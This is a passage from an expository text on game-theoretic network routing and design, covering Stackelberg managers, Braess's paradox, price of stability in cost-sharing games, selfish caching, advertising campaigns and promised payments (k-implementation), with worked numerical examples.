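The threshold rises with the number of users, because smaller users ignore more of the delay they cause. A few large users need less management when the network is nearly full, because there is so little spare capacity that a user who overloads a link causes long delays for its own traffic. Each user therefore splits its traffic almost in proportion to capacity, as the optimum requires. When traffic is very light, below a total of 0.11, no manager is needed because selfish users use only the largest link, which is also optimal.

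Korilis and his co-authors proved that the threshold never falls as users are added. They also conjectured that a manager can't enforce the optimum when there are infinitely many users who each take the quickest link. Kaporis and colleagues showed that a manager can, and found the smallest share of the traffic it must control to do so.

### The smallest share that is enough

In the example with five links, the optimal loads leave the largest link as the quickest, so negligible users will use only that one. The manager must carry everything on the other four, which is 0.598 of the traffic. Kaporis and colleagues call the smallest sufficient share the price of optimum, and their algorithm finds it for any parallel links whose delays rise with load:

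1. Compute the optimal loads and the loads that selfish users would choose.
2. On every link where the selfish load is below the optimal load, have the manager carry the whole optimal load.
3. Set those links aside and repeat with the remaining links and traffic, until the selfish loads equal the optimal ones.

In the first round, the manager takes over the three smallest links, which carry 0.360 in total. The link with capacity 0.4 is overloaded at this point, so the manager leaves it alone. When selfish users spread the remaining 0.640 over the two largest links, they put 0.220 on that link, less than its optimal 0.238. The manager takes it over in the second round, leaving the users with the largest link.

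The algorithm works because users avoid any link on which the manager puts at least the selfish load. To change the outcome, the manager must exceed the selfish load on at least one link. Otherwise, users fill every link up to its selfish load.

This is also why a very small share may achieve nothing. Yogeshwer Sharma and David Williamson studied the smallest share that allows any improvement on parallel links with straight-line delays. In Pigou's example, any share helps, because selfish users leave the second link empty. In the example with five links, a manager with less than 5.2 per cent of the traffic can't exceed the selfish load even on the smallest link. With more than that, it can put a little extra there and reduce the total delay.

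The optimum may not be worth enforcing. With five links, the manager needs to control 60 per cent of the traffic to reduce the total delay by 7 per cent, from 6.76 without a manager to 6.30 at the optimum. The other users' delay falls from 6.76 to 5.0, while the average delay of the managed traffic rises from 6.76 to 7.1.

The managed traffic can never travel faster on average than the rest because, as Correa and Stier-Moses note in *Stackelberg Routing in Atomic Network Games*, the other users choose after the leader and always take the quickest route. A company that offered to route vehicles for the public good would have trouble keeping its customers, because they could save time by leaving. The approach suits a network operator better, since it can route its own traffic without needing volunteers.

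For networks with more complicated shapes, Alexis Kaporis and Paul Spirakis later found an efficient way to compute the smallest sufficient share.

### What a smaller share can achieve

A manager whose share is below the threshold wants to get as close to the optimum as it can. Roughgarden proved that finding its best strategy is NP-hard, even for parallel links with straight-line delays. He proposed a simple rule called largest latency first. The manager computes the optimal loads, then fills links to those loads, starting with the link that would be slowest at its optimal load and moving to the next slowest until its traffic runs out. This puts the manager's traffic on the links that selfish users find least attractive.

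With a share α of the traffic, this rule keeps the social cost on parallel links to at most 1/α times the optimum, whatever the delay functions are. Without a manager there is no such limit. Suppose the delay on the first link in Pigou's example is instead the hundredth power of its load. Selfish users still all take that link and the social cost is still 1, but the optimum is about 0.055, because the first link has almost no delay until it is nearly full. A manager needs only 4.5 per cent of the traffic to enforce that optimum, which cuts the social cost by a factor of about 18.

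Correa and Stier-Moses give a short proof of the 1/α bound. Under Roughgarden's rule, no link that the manager uses ends up with more than its optimal load, so the total delay of the manager's traffic is no higher than the optimal total delay for all the traffic. The other users' delay per unit of traffic is no higher than the manager's, so the total delay for everyone is at most 1/α times the manager's total.

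When delays are linear in load and the manager controls a share α of the traffic, Roughgarden's bound on the ratio of the social cost to the optimum is 4/(3 + α). A two-link example shows that this bound can't be improved at α = 1/2. The first link's delay is twice its load, and the second's is always 1. Selfish users put half the traffic on each link, for a social cost of 1. The optimum puts a quarter on the first link and has a social cost of 7/8. The manager needs more than half the traffic to exceed the selfish load on the second link, so with exactly half it can't change the outcome. The ratio is therefore 8/7, which equals the bound.

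An even simpler rule is for the manager to divide its traffic among the links in the same proportions as the optimum. In Pigou's example, a manager with half the traffic would put a quarter on each link. The first link would then carry a load of 3/4, and the social cost would be 13/16 instead of 3/4. The rule is useful because its guarantee doesn't require parallel links. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos, in *Stackelberg Strategies for Selfish Routing in General Multicommodity Networks*, prove that with straight-line delays the rule's bound falls steadily from 4/3 to 1 in any network as the manager's share grows from 0 to 1. Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010), in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, show that in such networks the rule's social cost is within 12 per cent of that of the manager's best strategy.

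Swamy extends the bounds to other networks and delays. If ρ is the price of anarchy for some class of delay functions, a manager of parallel links can reduce it to α + (1 − α)ρ. When ρ is 10 and the manager controls half the traffic, this gives 5.5, which is weaker than Roughgarden's bound of 2. Swamy also proves a bound of 1 + 1/α for series-parallel networks, which are built from a single link by repeatedly splitting links into consecutive links or adding new links parallel to them.

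### Networks where no strategy is enough

Roughgarden asked whether a manager with a fixed share of the traffic can keep the social cost within some multiple of the optimum, whatever the network. Bonifaci and colleagues proved that the answer is no, even if all the traffic has the same start and destination.

The network has a long road made up of k stretches. Each stretch has a side road beside it with a delay of 1. A stretch of the long road has no delay up to a certain load, and then its delay rises to 1. Suppose the manager controls half the traffic. A good solution sends a quarter of the traffic along the whole long road without delay and divides the other three quarters among the side roads, for a total delay of 3/4.

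A user on a side road saves time by cutting across to the long road for one stretch, as long as that stretch's delay is below 1. Each user who cuts across adds to the delay on only one stretch, but the traffic on the long road passes through all of them. To prevent this, the manager would have to control all the side-road traffic, which is three quarters of the total, but it controls only half. Bonifaci and colleagues show that the delay on the stretches then averages at least about 1/3, however the manager routes its share. The long road takes at least k/3, so the quarter of the traffic on it has a total delay of at least k/12, which is k/9 times the good solution's 3/4. Ninety stretches are enough to make the social cost ten times the optimum.

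The result holds for any share short of all the traffic, but the network has to be larger when the manager controls more. If the manager controls 90 per cent, a tenfold loss requires about 3,600 stretches by the same calculation. Bonifaci and colleagues also prove that, for a given share, the size of the network limits the loss under largest latency first.

They point out that a navigation service that routes only its own customers, and cares only about their travel time, may be unable to protect even them. Its customers' total travel time can be any number of times higher than the lowest possible total for all drivers.

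Po-An Chen and David Kempe had shown that if every user gives the same positive weight β to the average delay, the social cost is at most 1/β times the optimum for a broad class of delays. But if some fixed share of the users is entirely selfish, the social cost in the network with side roads can again be any number of times the optimum, however considerate the others are. This follows from the result about the manager, which holds for any routing the manager chooses and so covers whatever considerate users might do.

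With a strategy from Bonifaci and colleagues, a manager in such a network can still guarantee that the social cost is never higher than the optimum for the same network with 1 + √(1 − α) times as much traffic, where α is the share the manager controls. This factor is 2 when the manager controls no traffic and 1.5 when the manager controls three quarters of it. For links with the queueing delays that Korilis and colleagues studied, a manager who controls three quarters of the traffic and can also increase every link's capacity by half will do at least as well as the optimum in the original network.

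A manager who routes traffic carelessly can make delays worse than they would be with no manager. In an example by Correa and Stier-Moses, the traffic can cross any of several links or zigzag through all of them in turn. With 20 links, each with a delay of twice its load, selfish users spread out evenly, and each has a delay of 0.1. If a manager with half the traffic sends it all along the zigzag, every link has a load of at least 1/2, and every user's delay is at least 1. But if the manager never puts more on a link than the optimum does, the worst case for any given class of delay functions is no worse than it would be without a manager.

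Even with that precaution, the results can still be surprising when the manager controls nearly all the traffic. Correa and Stier-Moses describe two routes, each made up of a fast road and a slow road whose delay is always 1. Each fast road has almost no delay when it carries half the traffic, but its delay reaches 1 at 50.5 per cent. A connecting road lets users take both fast roads, one after the other. The optimum sends half the traffic along each route, for a total delay of about 1.

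Suppose a leader controls 99.5 per cent of the traffic and sends 50 per cent, the optimal load, along one route and its remaining 49.5 per cent along the other. The 0.5 per cent of users it does not control take both fast roads, which raises the load on the first route's fast road to 50.5 per cent. Everyone on that route then has a delay of 2, and the total delay rises to about 1.5. If the leader split its traffic evenly between the routes, the total would stay within about 4 per cent of the optimum.

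With tolls, a manager does not need to control any traffic. In Pigou's example, a toll of 1/2 on the first link makes users indifferent between the two links when half of them take each, which is the optimum. But users on the first link bear a delay of 1/2 and pay a toll of 1/2, so nobody is better off unless the money is returned to them. Swamy proves that, in any network, tolls can also make the optimum an equilibrium for large users who can split their traffic. But large users in a general network may have several equilibria, and the theorem guarantees only that the optimum is one of them, so the tolls may not enforce it.

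### A leader who routes for itself

A leader who cares only about its own traffic can raise the social cost by moving first. Goldberg and Polpinit give an example with two firms and two links. The first link's delay equals its load, and the second's is always 6/5. Firm 1 has 3/5 of the traffic and Firm 2 has 2/5, and each wants to minimise its own total delay.

| | Firm 1's delay | Firm 2's delay | Social cost |
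|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose simultaneously** | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| **Firm 1 leads** | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.93 |

If the firms choose simultaneously, each puts 0.4 on the first link. If Firm 1 leads, it puts all of its 0.6 there, and Firm 2 puts only 0.3 there and sends its other 0.1 over the slow link. Firm 1's cost falls by 0.02 and Firm 2's rises by 0.07. The social cost rises by 5.7 per cent, further above the optimum of 0.84.

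This game has the same structure as Stackelberg's duopoly. Firm 1 crowds the shared link so that Firm 2 will leave it. Once Firm 2 has left, Firm 1 would rather cut its own load on that link to 0.45, so it needs a binding commitment to the higher load. The manager who enforces the optimum does not need a binding commitment.

Goldberg and Polpinit found that leadership can raise the social cost by up to 5.7 per cent, the largest increase possible, with two links and straight-line delays. With any number of parallel links, two firms and straight-line delays, they prove that the increase is at most 32.2 per cent. If each link's delay is proportional to its load, with no fixed part, leadership doesn't raise the cost at all. Curved delays can make the increase larger. In one of their examples, the first link's delay is the fourth power of its load, and leadership raises the social cost by 16.9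 per cent.

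## A network owner who places capacity, a starting configuration or a few users

A manager who enforces the optimum in Pigou's example must keep holding traffic on the slow link. A network owner can also decide where to build capacity, choose the network's starting configuration, or hold a few users in place until the others follow. Some of these measures keep working after the owner stops intervening.

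### Capacity

Korilis, Lazar and Orda (1995), in *Architecting noncooperative networks*, distinguish two points at which someone can influence a network of selfish users. A designer can set each link's capacity before the network opens, and a manager can route part of the traffic while it runs. The designer is also a credible leader, because rebuilding links is expensive. But each choice of capacities creates a different game, so the designer chooses among games rather than among the equilibria of one game.

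Extra capacity can make the equilibrium worse. Dietrich Braess published the standard example in 1968, in which one unit of traffic travels from Start to End through either A or B.

| Road | Delay |
|---|---|
| Start to A | equal to its load |
| A to End | always 1 |
| Start to B | always 1 |
| B to End | equal to its load |

In equilibrium half the traffic takes each route, and everyone's delay is 1.5, which is also the optimum. Now someone builds a road from A to B with no delay. A driver at A used to face a delay of 1 on the road to End, but can now cross to B and finish on a road with a delay of 1/2. Drivers switch until, in the new equilibrium, everyone goes from Start to A to B to End. The two roads that slow down under load now each carry all the traffic, so everyone's delay is 2. Nobody gains by returning to an old route, which would also take 2.

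A slower connecting road does less harm. If its delay d is above 1/2, nobody uses it. If d is below 1/2, a share 1 − 2d of the drivers use it and everyone's delay is 2 − d. Below 1/2, any reduction in d therefore lengthens every driver's journey by the same amount.

The owner could close the road again, but in a large network it is hard to tell which roads to close. Roughgarden proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method for general delay functions can guarantee a delay within a factor of n/2 of the best achievable by removing roads, where n is the number of junctions.

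Braess's paradox doesn't occur on parallel links. Extra capacity on one link draws traffic away from the others, so no link ends up slower. The designer still has to decide where to put the capacity. Suppose a link with capacity c and load f has the queueing delay 1/(c − f), and one user controls all the traffic and uses every link. From the formulas for the optimal loads in the previous section, the total delay is

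(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₘ)² / (C − R) − m,

where C is the total capacity, R is the total traffic and m is the number of links. Adding a given amount of capacity has the same effect on C wherever it goes. But the sum of the square roots rises least if all of it goes to the largest link, because the square root grows more slowly at higher values. A designer facing one user should therefore put all the new capacity there. Korilis, Lazar and Orda (1997), in *Capacity allocation under noncooperative routing*, show that the best allocation for several selfish users is the same as for one.

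The table shows the total delay when the designer adds 0.3 units of capacity to the previous section's five-link network, which carries total traffic of 1.

| Where the new capacity goes | One user | Negligible users |
|---|---|---|
| No new capacity | 6.30 | 6.76 |
| All on the smallest link | 4.55 | 4.81 |
| Equally on all five | 4.53 | 4.81 |
| All on the largest link | 4.04 | 4.76 |

Users who are each negligibly small equalise the delays, so as long as they use all five links, their delay depends only on the total capacity. Putting the new capacity on the largest link helps them slightly more because they then stop using the smallest one.

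For networks of other shapes, *Avoiding the Braess paradox in non-cooperative networks* (Korilis, Lazar and Orda, 1999) shows that the designer can avoid the paradox by adding capacity across the whole network, or by concentrating on direct connections between origins and destinations. Queueing delays show why the first method works. If every link's capacity doubles, the delay on a link with original capacity c and load f changes from 1/(c − f) to 1/(2c − f), which is half the old link's delay at load f/2. The new network therefore behaves like the old one with half the traffic, except that every delay is also halved.

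A direct link helps because it takes traffic off the other links without sending any new traffic over them. Suppose the builders in Braess's example had added a road straight from Start to End with a constant delay of 1.2. Sixty per cent of the drivers would take it, and everyone's delay would fall from 1.5 to 1.2.

Bhaskar, Ligett and Schulman (2013), in *The Network Improvement Problem for Equilibrium Routing*, study how to divide a fixed budget among links when spending on a link makes its delay less sensitive to load. One simple method is to find the spending that would be best if the designer could also assign routes, and then let users choose their own. If delays are straight-line functions of load, the resulting delay is at most 4/3 times the lowest equilibrium delay achievable with that budget. This is because the price of anarchy for such delays is at most 4/3, so the delay when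 users choose their own routes on the improved network is at most 4/3 times the delay under the best assigned routes. The delay under those assigned routes is no higher than the equilibrium delay under any other spending plan.

Guaranteeing anything better than 4/3 is NP-hard in general. Bhaskar and his co-authors find an efficient exact method for parallel paths, but the problem becomes hard again when several sets of parallel links are connected in series.

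### Starting the network in its best equilibrium

*The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, studies a network whose users each need to connect certain points. Every link has a fixed cost, which its users split equally. Each user therefore pays less for a link when more users share it, and there may be many equilibria.

Suppose k users need to get from one point to another. They can take a link that costs k or a link that costs 1, and the users of a link split its cost equally. If all of them take the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who switched alone would also pay 1, so this is an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is k. If the owner starts everyone on the cheap link instead, each pays 1/k and nobody gains by switching.

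The owner has only proposed an equilibrium here, because the higher-cost one still exists. But users who start in the proposed equilibrium only have to stay there, which is easier than getting a group of strangers to switch together. The price of stability, the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, measures how well an owner can do this way.

The owner can't always start the network at its optimum. In one example, four users want to reach the same destination. Each has a private link to it, costing 1 for the first user, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and 1/4 for the fourth. Each can also take a free link to a common junction, from which a shared link costing 1.01 leads to the destination. All the links are one-way.

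The cheapest arrangement is for all four users to use the shared link, at a total cost of 1.01, or 0.2525 each. But the fourth user switches to a private link that costs 0.25. The other three now pay about 0.337 each, so the third switches to a private link that costs 0.333. The remaining two pay 0.505 each, so the second switches to one that costs 0.5. The first is left paying 1.01 and switches to one that costs 1.

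Now everyone uses a private link, and the total cost is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 25/12, or about 2.08. This is the only equilibrium, because the sharing user with the cheapest private link always wants to leave. The price of stability is 2.06 and approaches 25/12 as the cost of the shared link falls towards 1. If the shared link costs exactly 1, the price of stability drops to 1, because the fourth user is then indifferent between sharing and leaving, so sharing is also an equilibrium, though not a strict one.

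With k users, the same construction gives the harmonic number H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. Anshelevich and his co-authors prove that the price of stability never exceeds H(k). Their proof uses a potential, a function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost when only that player switches.

1. For a link that costs c and has x users, let the potential be c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x). Add this up over all the links to get the potential Φ of the whole arrangement.
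2. A user who leaves a link with x users stops paying c/x, and the link's potential falls by c/x. A user who joins a link and becomes its x-th user starts paying c/x, and its potential rises by c/x. So Φ changes by exactly the change in that user's cost.
3. For any arrangement, Φ is at least the total cost, because the sum in brackets is at least 1 for every link in use. It is at most H(k) times the total cost, because no link has more than k users.
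4. Start at the optimum and let users switch one at a time, whenever switching saves them money. Each switch lowers Φ. There are finitely many arrangements, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium.
5. The total cost at that equilibrium is at most its Φ, which is at most Φ at the optimum, which is at most H(k) times the optimal cost.

In the four-user example, Φ is 1.01 × 25/12 when everyone shares and 25/12 at the equilibrium, so each of these steps is nearly tight.

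Harmonic numbers grow slowly. H(10) is about 2.9, H(100) about 5.2 and H(1,000) about 7.5. The proof also gives the owner an alternative to searching for the best equilibrium, which is hard because, as Anshelevich and his co-authors show, finding a low-cost one is NP-complete. An owner who knows the optimum can set it up and let users move away from it, and the final cost will be at most H(k) times the optimum. With many users, though, this can take exponentially long.

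The bound depends on equal shares. If users pay in proportion to the traffic they send, no such potential exists, so the switching argument fails and the price of stability can grow in proportion to the number of users.

### Links that work in both directions

The four-user example also depends on one-way links. If all the links worked in both directions, every user could go to the junction, back along the fourth user's free link, and on to the destination over the private link that costs 1/4. All four would share that link and pay about 0.06 each, which would be both the optimum and an equilibrium.

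Nobody has found a two-way network nearly as bad as the harmonic bound allows. Christodoulou, Chung and colleagues, in *On the Price of Stability for Undirected Network Design*, show that with two users the price of stability is at most 4/3, and that some networks reach it. With three users the maximum is between about 1.54 and 1.65. For many users, Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani (2014), in *An $H_{n/2}$ Upper Bound on the Price of Stability*, lower the general bound from H(n) to just above H(n/2). With 100 users that would be about 4.5 instead of 5.2. The worst example they report has a price of stability of about 2.25, so even the lower bound may be far too high.

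Tighter bounds are known when the users want similar connections. For users who share one destination, a 2008 paper on two-way networks proves a bound on the price of stability of order log n / log log n, which grows slightly more slowly than the harmonic bound. In a broadcast game, every point in the network is a user who wants to receive a signal from the same source. *The price of stability for undirected broadcast network design* (Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli, 2020) proves that the price of stability in this game stays below a fixed number, however large the network.

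### Letting users decide who pays for what

The owner also chooses whether users split the cost of each link equally. In *Near-Optimal Network Design with Selfish Agents*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, each user instead offers any amount towards any link, and a link exists if the offers cover its cost. An owner can then propose unequal payments. In the four-user example, each user could pay a little under half the cost of their private link. Together these payments would cover the shared link, and no user would want to leave. If each user wants to connect one point to a common source, some equilibrium always costs as little as the optimum, so the price of stability is 1.

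In other networks this freedom leaves no equilibrium in pure strategies. One example is a square whose four sides are links costing 1 each. One user needs to connect two opposite corners, and the other user needs to connect the other two. Any three sides would serve both. Each user needs the middle side and a different one of the two outer sides, so each must pay 1 for an outer side, and at least one must also help pay for the middle. That user could pay less by buying only the fourth side, for 1, and using the outer side that the other has paid for. The same argument applies whichever three sides they choose.

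Even in such cases, the optimum is fairly stable. Anshelevich et al. prove that the cost of the optimal network can always be divided so that no user could cut their payment to less than a third of its original amount by deviating.

### Seeding copies of a file

An owner may also seed a network by placing the first copy of a file. In *Selfish Caching in Distributed Systems*, by Chun, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2004), each server needs a file and can either store a copy at a fixed cost or fetch it from the nearest copy at a cost equal to the distance. In equilibrium, the distance from any server to the nearest copy is at most the storage cost, and the distance between any two copies is at least the storage cost.

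Suppose a central server is at distance 1 from each of ten outer servers, and the outer servers are at distance 2 from each other. Storing a copy of a file costs 1.5, and fetching it costs the distance to the nearest copy. If the first copy is at the centre, each outer server fetches the file at a cost of 1 instead of storing it, and the total cost is 11.5. If the first copy is on an outer server, the other outer servers store their own copies because fetching the file would cost 2. The centre fetches the file from one of them, and the total cost is 16. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the owner selects one by deciding where to put the first copy.

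Seeding doesn't help when every equilibrium has too few copies. Chun and his co-authors describe two clusters of servers, where the distance is zero within a cluster and just under the storage cost between clusters. With 50 servers in each cluster, a storage cost of 10 and a distance of 9, one server stores the file and everyone in the other cluster fetches it, for a total cost of 460. One copy in each cluster would reduce the total to 20. But a server holding the second copy would save 1 by deleting it, although this would raise its cluster's total cost by 440, so every equilibrium has a single copy. If the other 49 servers in the cluster paid the holder a total of 1, it would have no reason to delete the copy.

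The two problems can occur together. Suppose 100 servers stand in a line, each at a distance of 1 from the next, and storing a copy costs 100. Once one server stores a copy, no other server is more than 99 away from it, so selfish servers store only one. The total cost is 5,050 if that copy is at the end of the line and 2,600 if it is in the middle. Several copies spread along the line would reduce the total to about 1,000. Seeding can therefore remove more than half of the excess cost in this network, but the total would still be about 2.6 times the optimum.

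Chun and his co-authors also simulated the game on two kinds of network resembling parts of the internet, with 1,000 random starting configurations for each storage cost. In the first kind, where a few points have very many connections, the worst equilibrium observed cost about 2.3 times the optimum. The best was close to the optimum at every storage cost they tried, so an owner who placed the copies well could have avoided nearly all the loss. In the second kind, the worst equilibrium cost almost three times the optimum, mainly because there were too few copies.

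### Holding a few users in place

Sometimes the network is already in a bad equilibrium, and the owner can't move everyone at once. Suppose ten users share a link costing 9, and an equivalent link costing 1 is empty. Each pays 0.9, and a user who switched alone would pay 1, so nobody moves.

The owner now moves one user to the cheap link and holds them there. The nine who remain on the expensive link pay 1 each, and any of them can switch and pay 1/2. Each switch raises the cost per user on the expensive link and lowers it on the cheap one, so everyone ends up on the cheap link and pays 0.1.

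This enforces the outcome, because switching is the better choice for each of the nine whatever the other eight do. The owner can then release the user it was holding, who now pays 0.1 and would pay 9 on the old link.

The worse the equilibrium is, the fewer users the owner must hold. If f of the ten users are on the cheap link and the others share a link costing c, the others switch to the cheap link when c/(10 − f) is greater than 1/(f + 1).

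| Cost of the expensive link | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users the owner must hold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A small waste is harder to remove than a large one, because users have less to gain by switching. When the owner can hold only a share a of a large group on the cheap link, the others may stay on the expensive link if its cost is less than about (1 − a)/a times that of the cheap one. The two links together then cost less than 1/a times the optimum.

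A similar bound holds for cost sharing in any network. *Stackelberg Strategies for Network Design Games* (Fanelli, Flammini and Moscardelli, 2013) shows that an owner who fixes the paths of a fraction a of the n users can lower the price of anarchy from n to at most 2(1 + 1/a). The owner can compute which paths to fix in polynomial time. If it controls 10 per cent of the users, the worst equilibrium costs at most 22 times the optimum. That is a large improvement for a network with 1,000 users, where the limit is otherwise 1,000, but it doesn't help a network with ten users, where the limit is already 10.

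An owner who controls some users permanently can sometimes do better than the price of stability. In the four-user example, suppose the owner keeps the fourth user on the shared link. The first user then joins, because sharing costs at most 0.505 and going alone costs 1. The second user then pays at most 0.337 instead of 0.5, and the third pays 0.2525 instead of 0.333. All four share, and the total cost is 1.01 instead of 2.08. The fourth user pays only 0.0025 more than it would alone, but if it is ever free to leave, it does, and the others follow one by one as before.

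### Temporary advice

An owner who can't hold anyone in place may still be able to persuade some users to try a better arrangement for a while. Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2013), in *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy*, model this as an advertising campaign:

1. The owner announces an action for each player.
2. Each player independently decides to follow the advice with probability α. Those who do are called receptive, and they keep following it for some time.
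3. The other players settle into an equilibrium among themselves, taking the receptive players' actions as given. If there are several such equilibria, the model assumes the worst.
4. The receptive players stop following the advice. All players then switch one at a time to whatever is best for them, until they reach an equilibrium of the whole game.

Suppose 100 commuters can each drive to work at a cost of 1 or share a bus that costs 10 in total. All of them drive, since a lone passenger would have to pay 10. The owner advertises the bus. If 20 people try it, they pay 0.5 each, and the drivers save money by joining them. When the campaign ends, everyone is on the bus and pays 0.1, so nobody goes back to driving.

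If only five people try the bus, each pays 2, and a driver who joined them would pay about 1.67. No driver joins, and the five return to their cars when the campaign ends. The campaign is certain to work if at least ten people are receptive. The probability of that is more than 99 per cent when α is 0.2, but only about 3 per cent when α is 0.05.

For cost-sharing games in general, Balcan and her co-authors prove that if the owner advertises the optimum, the expected cost of the final equilibrium is at most of order (log n)/α times the optimal cost. To see why, take a link that costs c and has x users at the optimum. On average, αx of them are receptive. Each of the other users could also use the link and share its cost with the receptive users, paying at most c/(αx) in expectation. Over all x users, these payments add up to at most c/α. The total cost at the end of step 3 is therefore at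 most a constant times the optimal cost divided by α.

In step 4 the total cost may rise again as people abandon the advice, but the potential can only fall. Since the potential is never more than H(n) times the total cost, the final cost is at most H(n) times the cost at the end of step 3.

A campaign can achieve far more than letting players learn from their own experience. Balcan and her co-authors show that in some cost-sharing games, players who react only to the costs they observe can't be relied on to get their total cost below about n/log n times the optimum in a reasonable number of steps.

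In other games the campaign has to reach more than half of the players. Suppose each person chooses one of two systems of measurement and loses 1 for every neighbour who uses the other. The best outcome is for everyone to use the same system, but two countries may be stuck with different ones because people deal mostly with their compatriots. If the campaign persuades 40 per cent of one country to change, the rest keep the old system because most of their neighbours still use it, and the 40 per cent later change back. If it persuades 60 per cent, the rest follow and the change is permanent. Balcan and her co-authors prove that, when everyone has enough neighbours, any α above 1/2 leads to the best outcome with high probability, while for any α below 1/2 there are networks in which no campaign helps much.

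In another model, players decide for themselves whether the advice is worth following. During a trial period, each player whose turn it is to move picks at random between following the advice and making a best reply. At a set time, everyone commits to one or the other. If the trial is long enough, the expected cost of a cost-sharing game is within a factor of order log n × log(nm) of the optimum, where m is the number of links. The factor can be a constant when each pair of endpoints has many users.

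Very small campaigns are enough in games where one player's switching off gives another a strong reason to switch on. *Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games by Exposing Global Information* (2011) studies sensors that each incur either a cost for being on or a penalty for every nearby area that no sensor covers. Suppose a central sensor shares one area with each of 100 outer sensors, being on costs 1/2, and the penalty for an uncovered area is 1. The best outcome is for only the central sensor to be on, but having only the outer sensors on is also an equilibrium, at 100 times the total cost. If even one outer sensor follows the advice to switch off, the central sensor is better off switching on, and the other outer sensors then switch off too. If each sensor follows the advice with probability α = 5 per cent, the campaign works more than 99 per cent of the time.

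Advice can also fail even when nearly everyone follows it. In *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, by Balcan, Blum and Mansour, each job chooses a machine and waits until that machine has finished all its work. Suppose there are 1,000 jobs, grouped in pairs, and each job has its own machine. A job takes 0.001 hours on its own machine, an hour on its partner's, and two hours on any other. If two partners are on each other's machines, each waits an hour. A job that switched back alone would share its machine with its partner and wait 1.001 hours, so neither moves.

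If either job in a pair follows the advice and goes to its own machine, the other does best to do the same. Even if 90 per cent of jobs are receptive, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of the 500 pairs has no receptive job. That pair stays where it is, and the last job finishes a thousand times later than necessary. Making the short jobs shorter makes this ratio as large as we like.

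An owner who could choose which jobs to direct would need only one from each pair. Without that paired structure, choosing the jobs helps much less. For n jobs and m machines, Balcan and her co-authors prove that there is always a set of n − n/m jobs whose cooperation leads to the optimum. With 1,000 jobs and 1,000 machines, that means directing 999 jobs.

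## Promising payments that need not be made

An owner who can't control which link users choose may still be able to insure them against switching alone. Suppose again that ten users share a link costing 9 while an equivalent link costing 1 is empty. A user who switches alone pays 1 instead of 0.9. If the owner promises 0.11 to anyone who ends up alone on the cheap link, switching saves each user money whatever the others do. All ten therefore switch, and the owner pays nothing because nobody is alone.

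The same idea works in Aumann's stag hunt. A trusted outsider promises 8 to a hunter who goes for the stag while the other hunts hares. With the promise included, the payoffs are:

| | Calliope: Stag | Calliope: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: Stag** | 9, 9 | 8, 8 |
| **Artemis: Hare** | 8, 8 | 7, 7 |

Each hunter now gets 1 more from Stag than from Hare whatever the other does, so both hunt the stag and the outsider pays nothing. Any promise above 7 leads both to hunt the stag. The landowner who wanted the stag off her land could therefore have promised 7.5 to a lone stag hunter instead of hiring a keeper. She would have kept the full 10, whereas with the keeper she kept less than 8.13.

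### The price of an outcome

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, study an outsider who can influence a game only by promising payments, which may depend on what every player does. The outsider can't change the rules, forbid any strategy or fine anyone.

They assume only that players never use a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it gives the player at least as much whatever the others do, and more in at least one case. A set of promises implements an outcome if, once we add the promised payments to the payoffs, each player's part in that outcome dominates all their other strategies. The price of the outcome is the least total the outsider must pay when everyone complies.

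Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that in a finite game where every player has at least two strategies, the price of an outcome z is

k(z) = sum over players i of max over x of [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)],

where Uᵢ is player i's payoff and z₋ᵢ is what the others do in z. Each term is the most that one player could gain by switching alone. The price is therefore zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium. The proof has two halves:

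1. The outsider can't pay less. Suppose a player would gain g by switching from their part in z to x while the others stay put. For the player's part in z to dominate x, it must do at least as well as x in this case too, so the outsider must add at least g to the player's payoff in z.
2. The outsider needn't pay more. It promises each player their greatest gain from switching if everyone plays z. If a player keeps to z and someone else departs from it, it promises enough to make keeping to z the player's best choice. Everyone then plays z, so these larger promises never fall due.

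In the prisoner's dilemma between two partners, each would gain 1 by switching from high to low effort, so the price of high effort from both is 2. The partners' total payoff, not counting the payments, also rises by 2, from 12 to 14.

In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two users each choose between a fast server and a slow one. A user alone gets 6 from the fast server or 4 from the slow one, and sharing a server halves its value. In both equilibria the users choose different servers, and each user would rather have the fast one. The outsider promises 10 to the first user if both choose the fast server, and 10 to the second if both choose the slow one. The first user then does best on the fast server whatever the second does, and the second does best on the slow one whatever the first does. Since they choose different servers, neither promise comes due, and the outsider has decided who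 gets the fast server without paying anything.

The outsider could also treat the users equally by tossing a coin, privately telling each user which server to take, and promising 10 to a user who follows the advice when the other doesn't. Each user's expected payoff is then 5. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that an outsider who can make such private recommendations can implement any correlated equilibrium at no cost.

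Some zero-price outcomes are equilibria that aren't strict, and promises secure these less reliably. In Game 2, a leader could not enforce (T, l), because a follower who sees T gets 9 from either column. An outsider can promise the follower 2 for playing l against B, and the leader 6 for playing T against r. Each player's strategy in (T, l) then dominates the alternative. But a follower who is certain of T is still indifferent, so (T, r) is also an equilibrium of the new game, and the outsider owes the leader 6 if it is played. If an equilibrium is strict, promises can make each player's strategy strictly better whatever the other player does, so no other equilibrium remains.

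### Trusting the outsider

With this method, each player has to trust the outsider instead of the other player. Suppose Artemis thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the outsider would pay. The promise of 8 is then worth 4 to her, and she hunts the stag only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that Calliope will too, compared with 87.5 per cent without the promise. Stag is therefore no longer dominant. A promise of 15 would make it dominant again, unless she found the larger sum harder to believe. If the outsider's promises work, it never has to pay, so it never proves that it would have.

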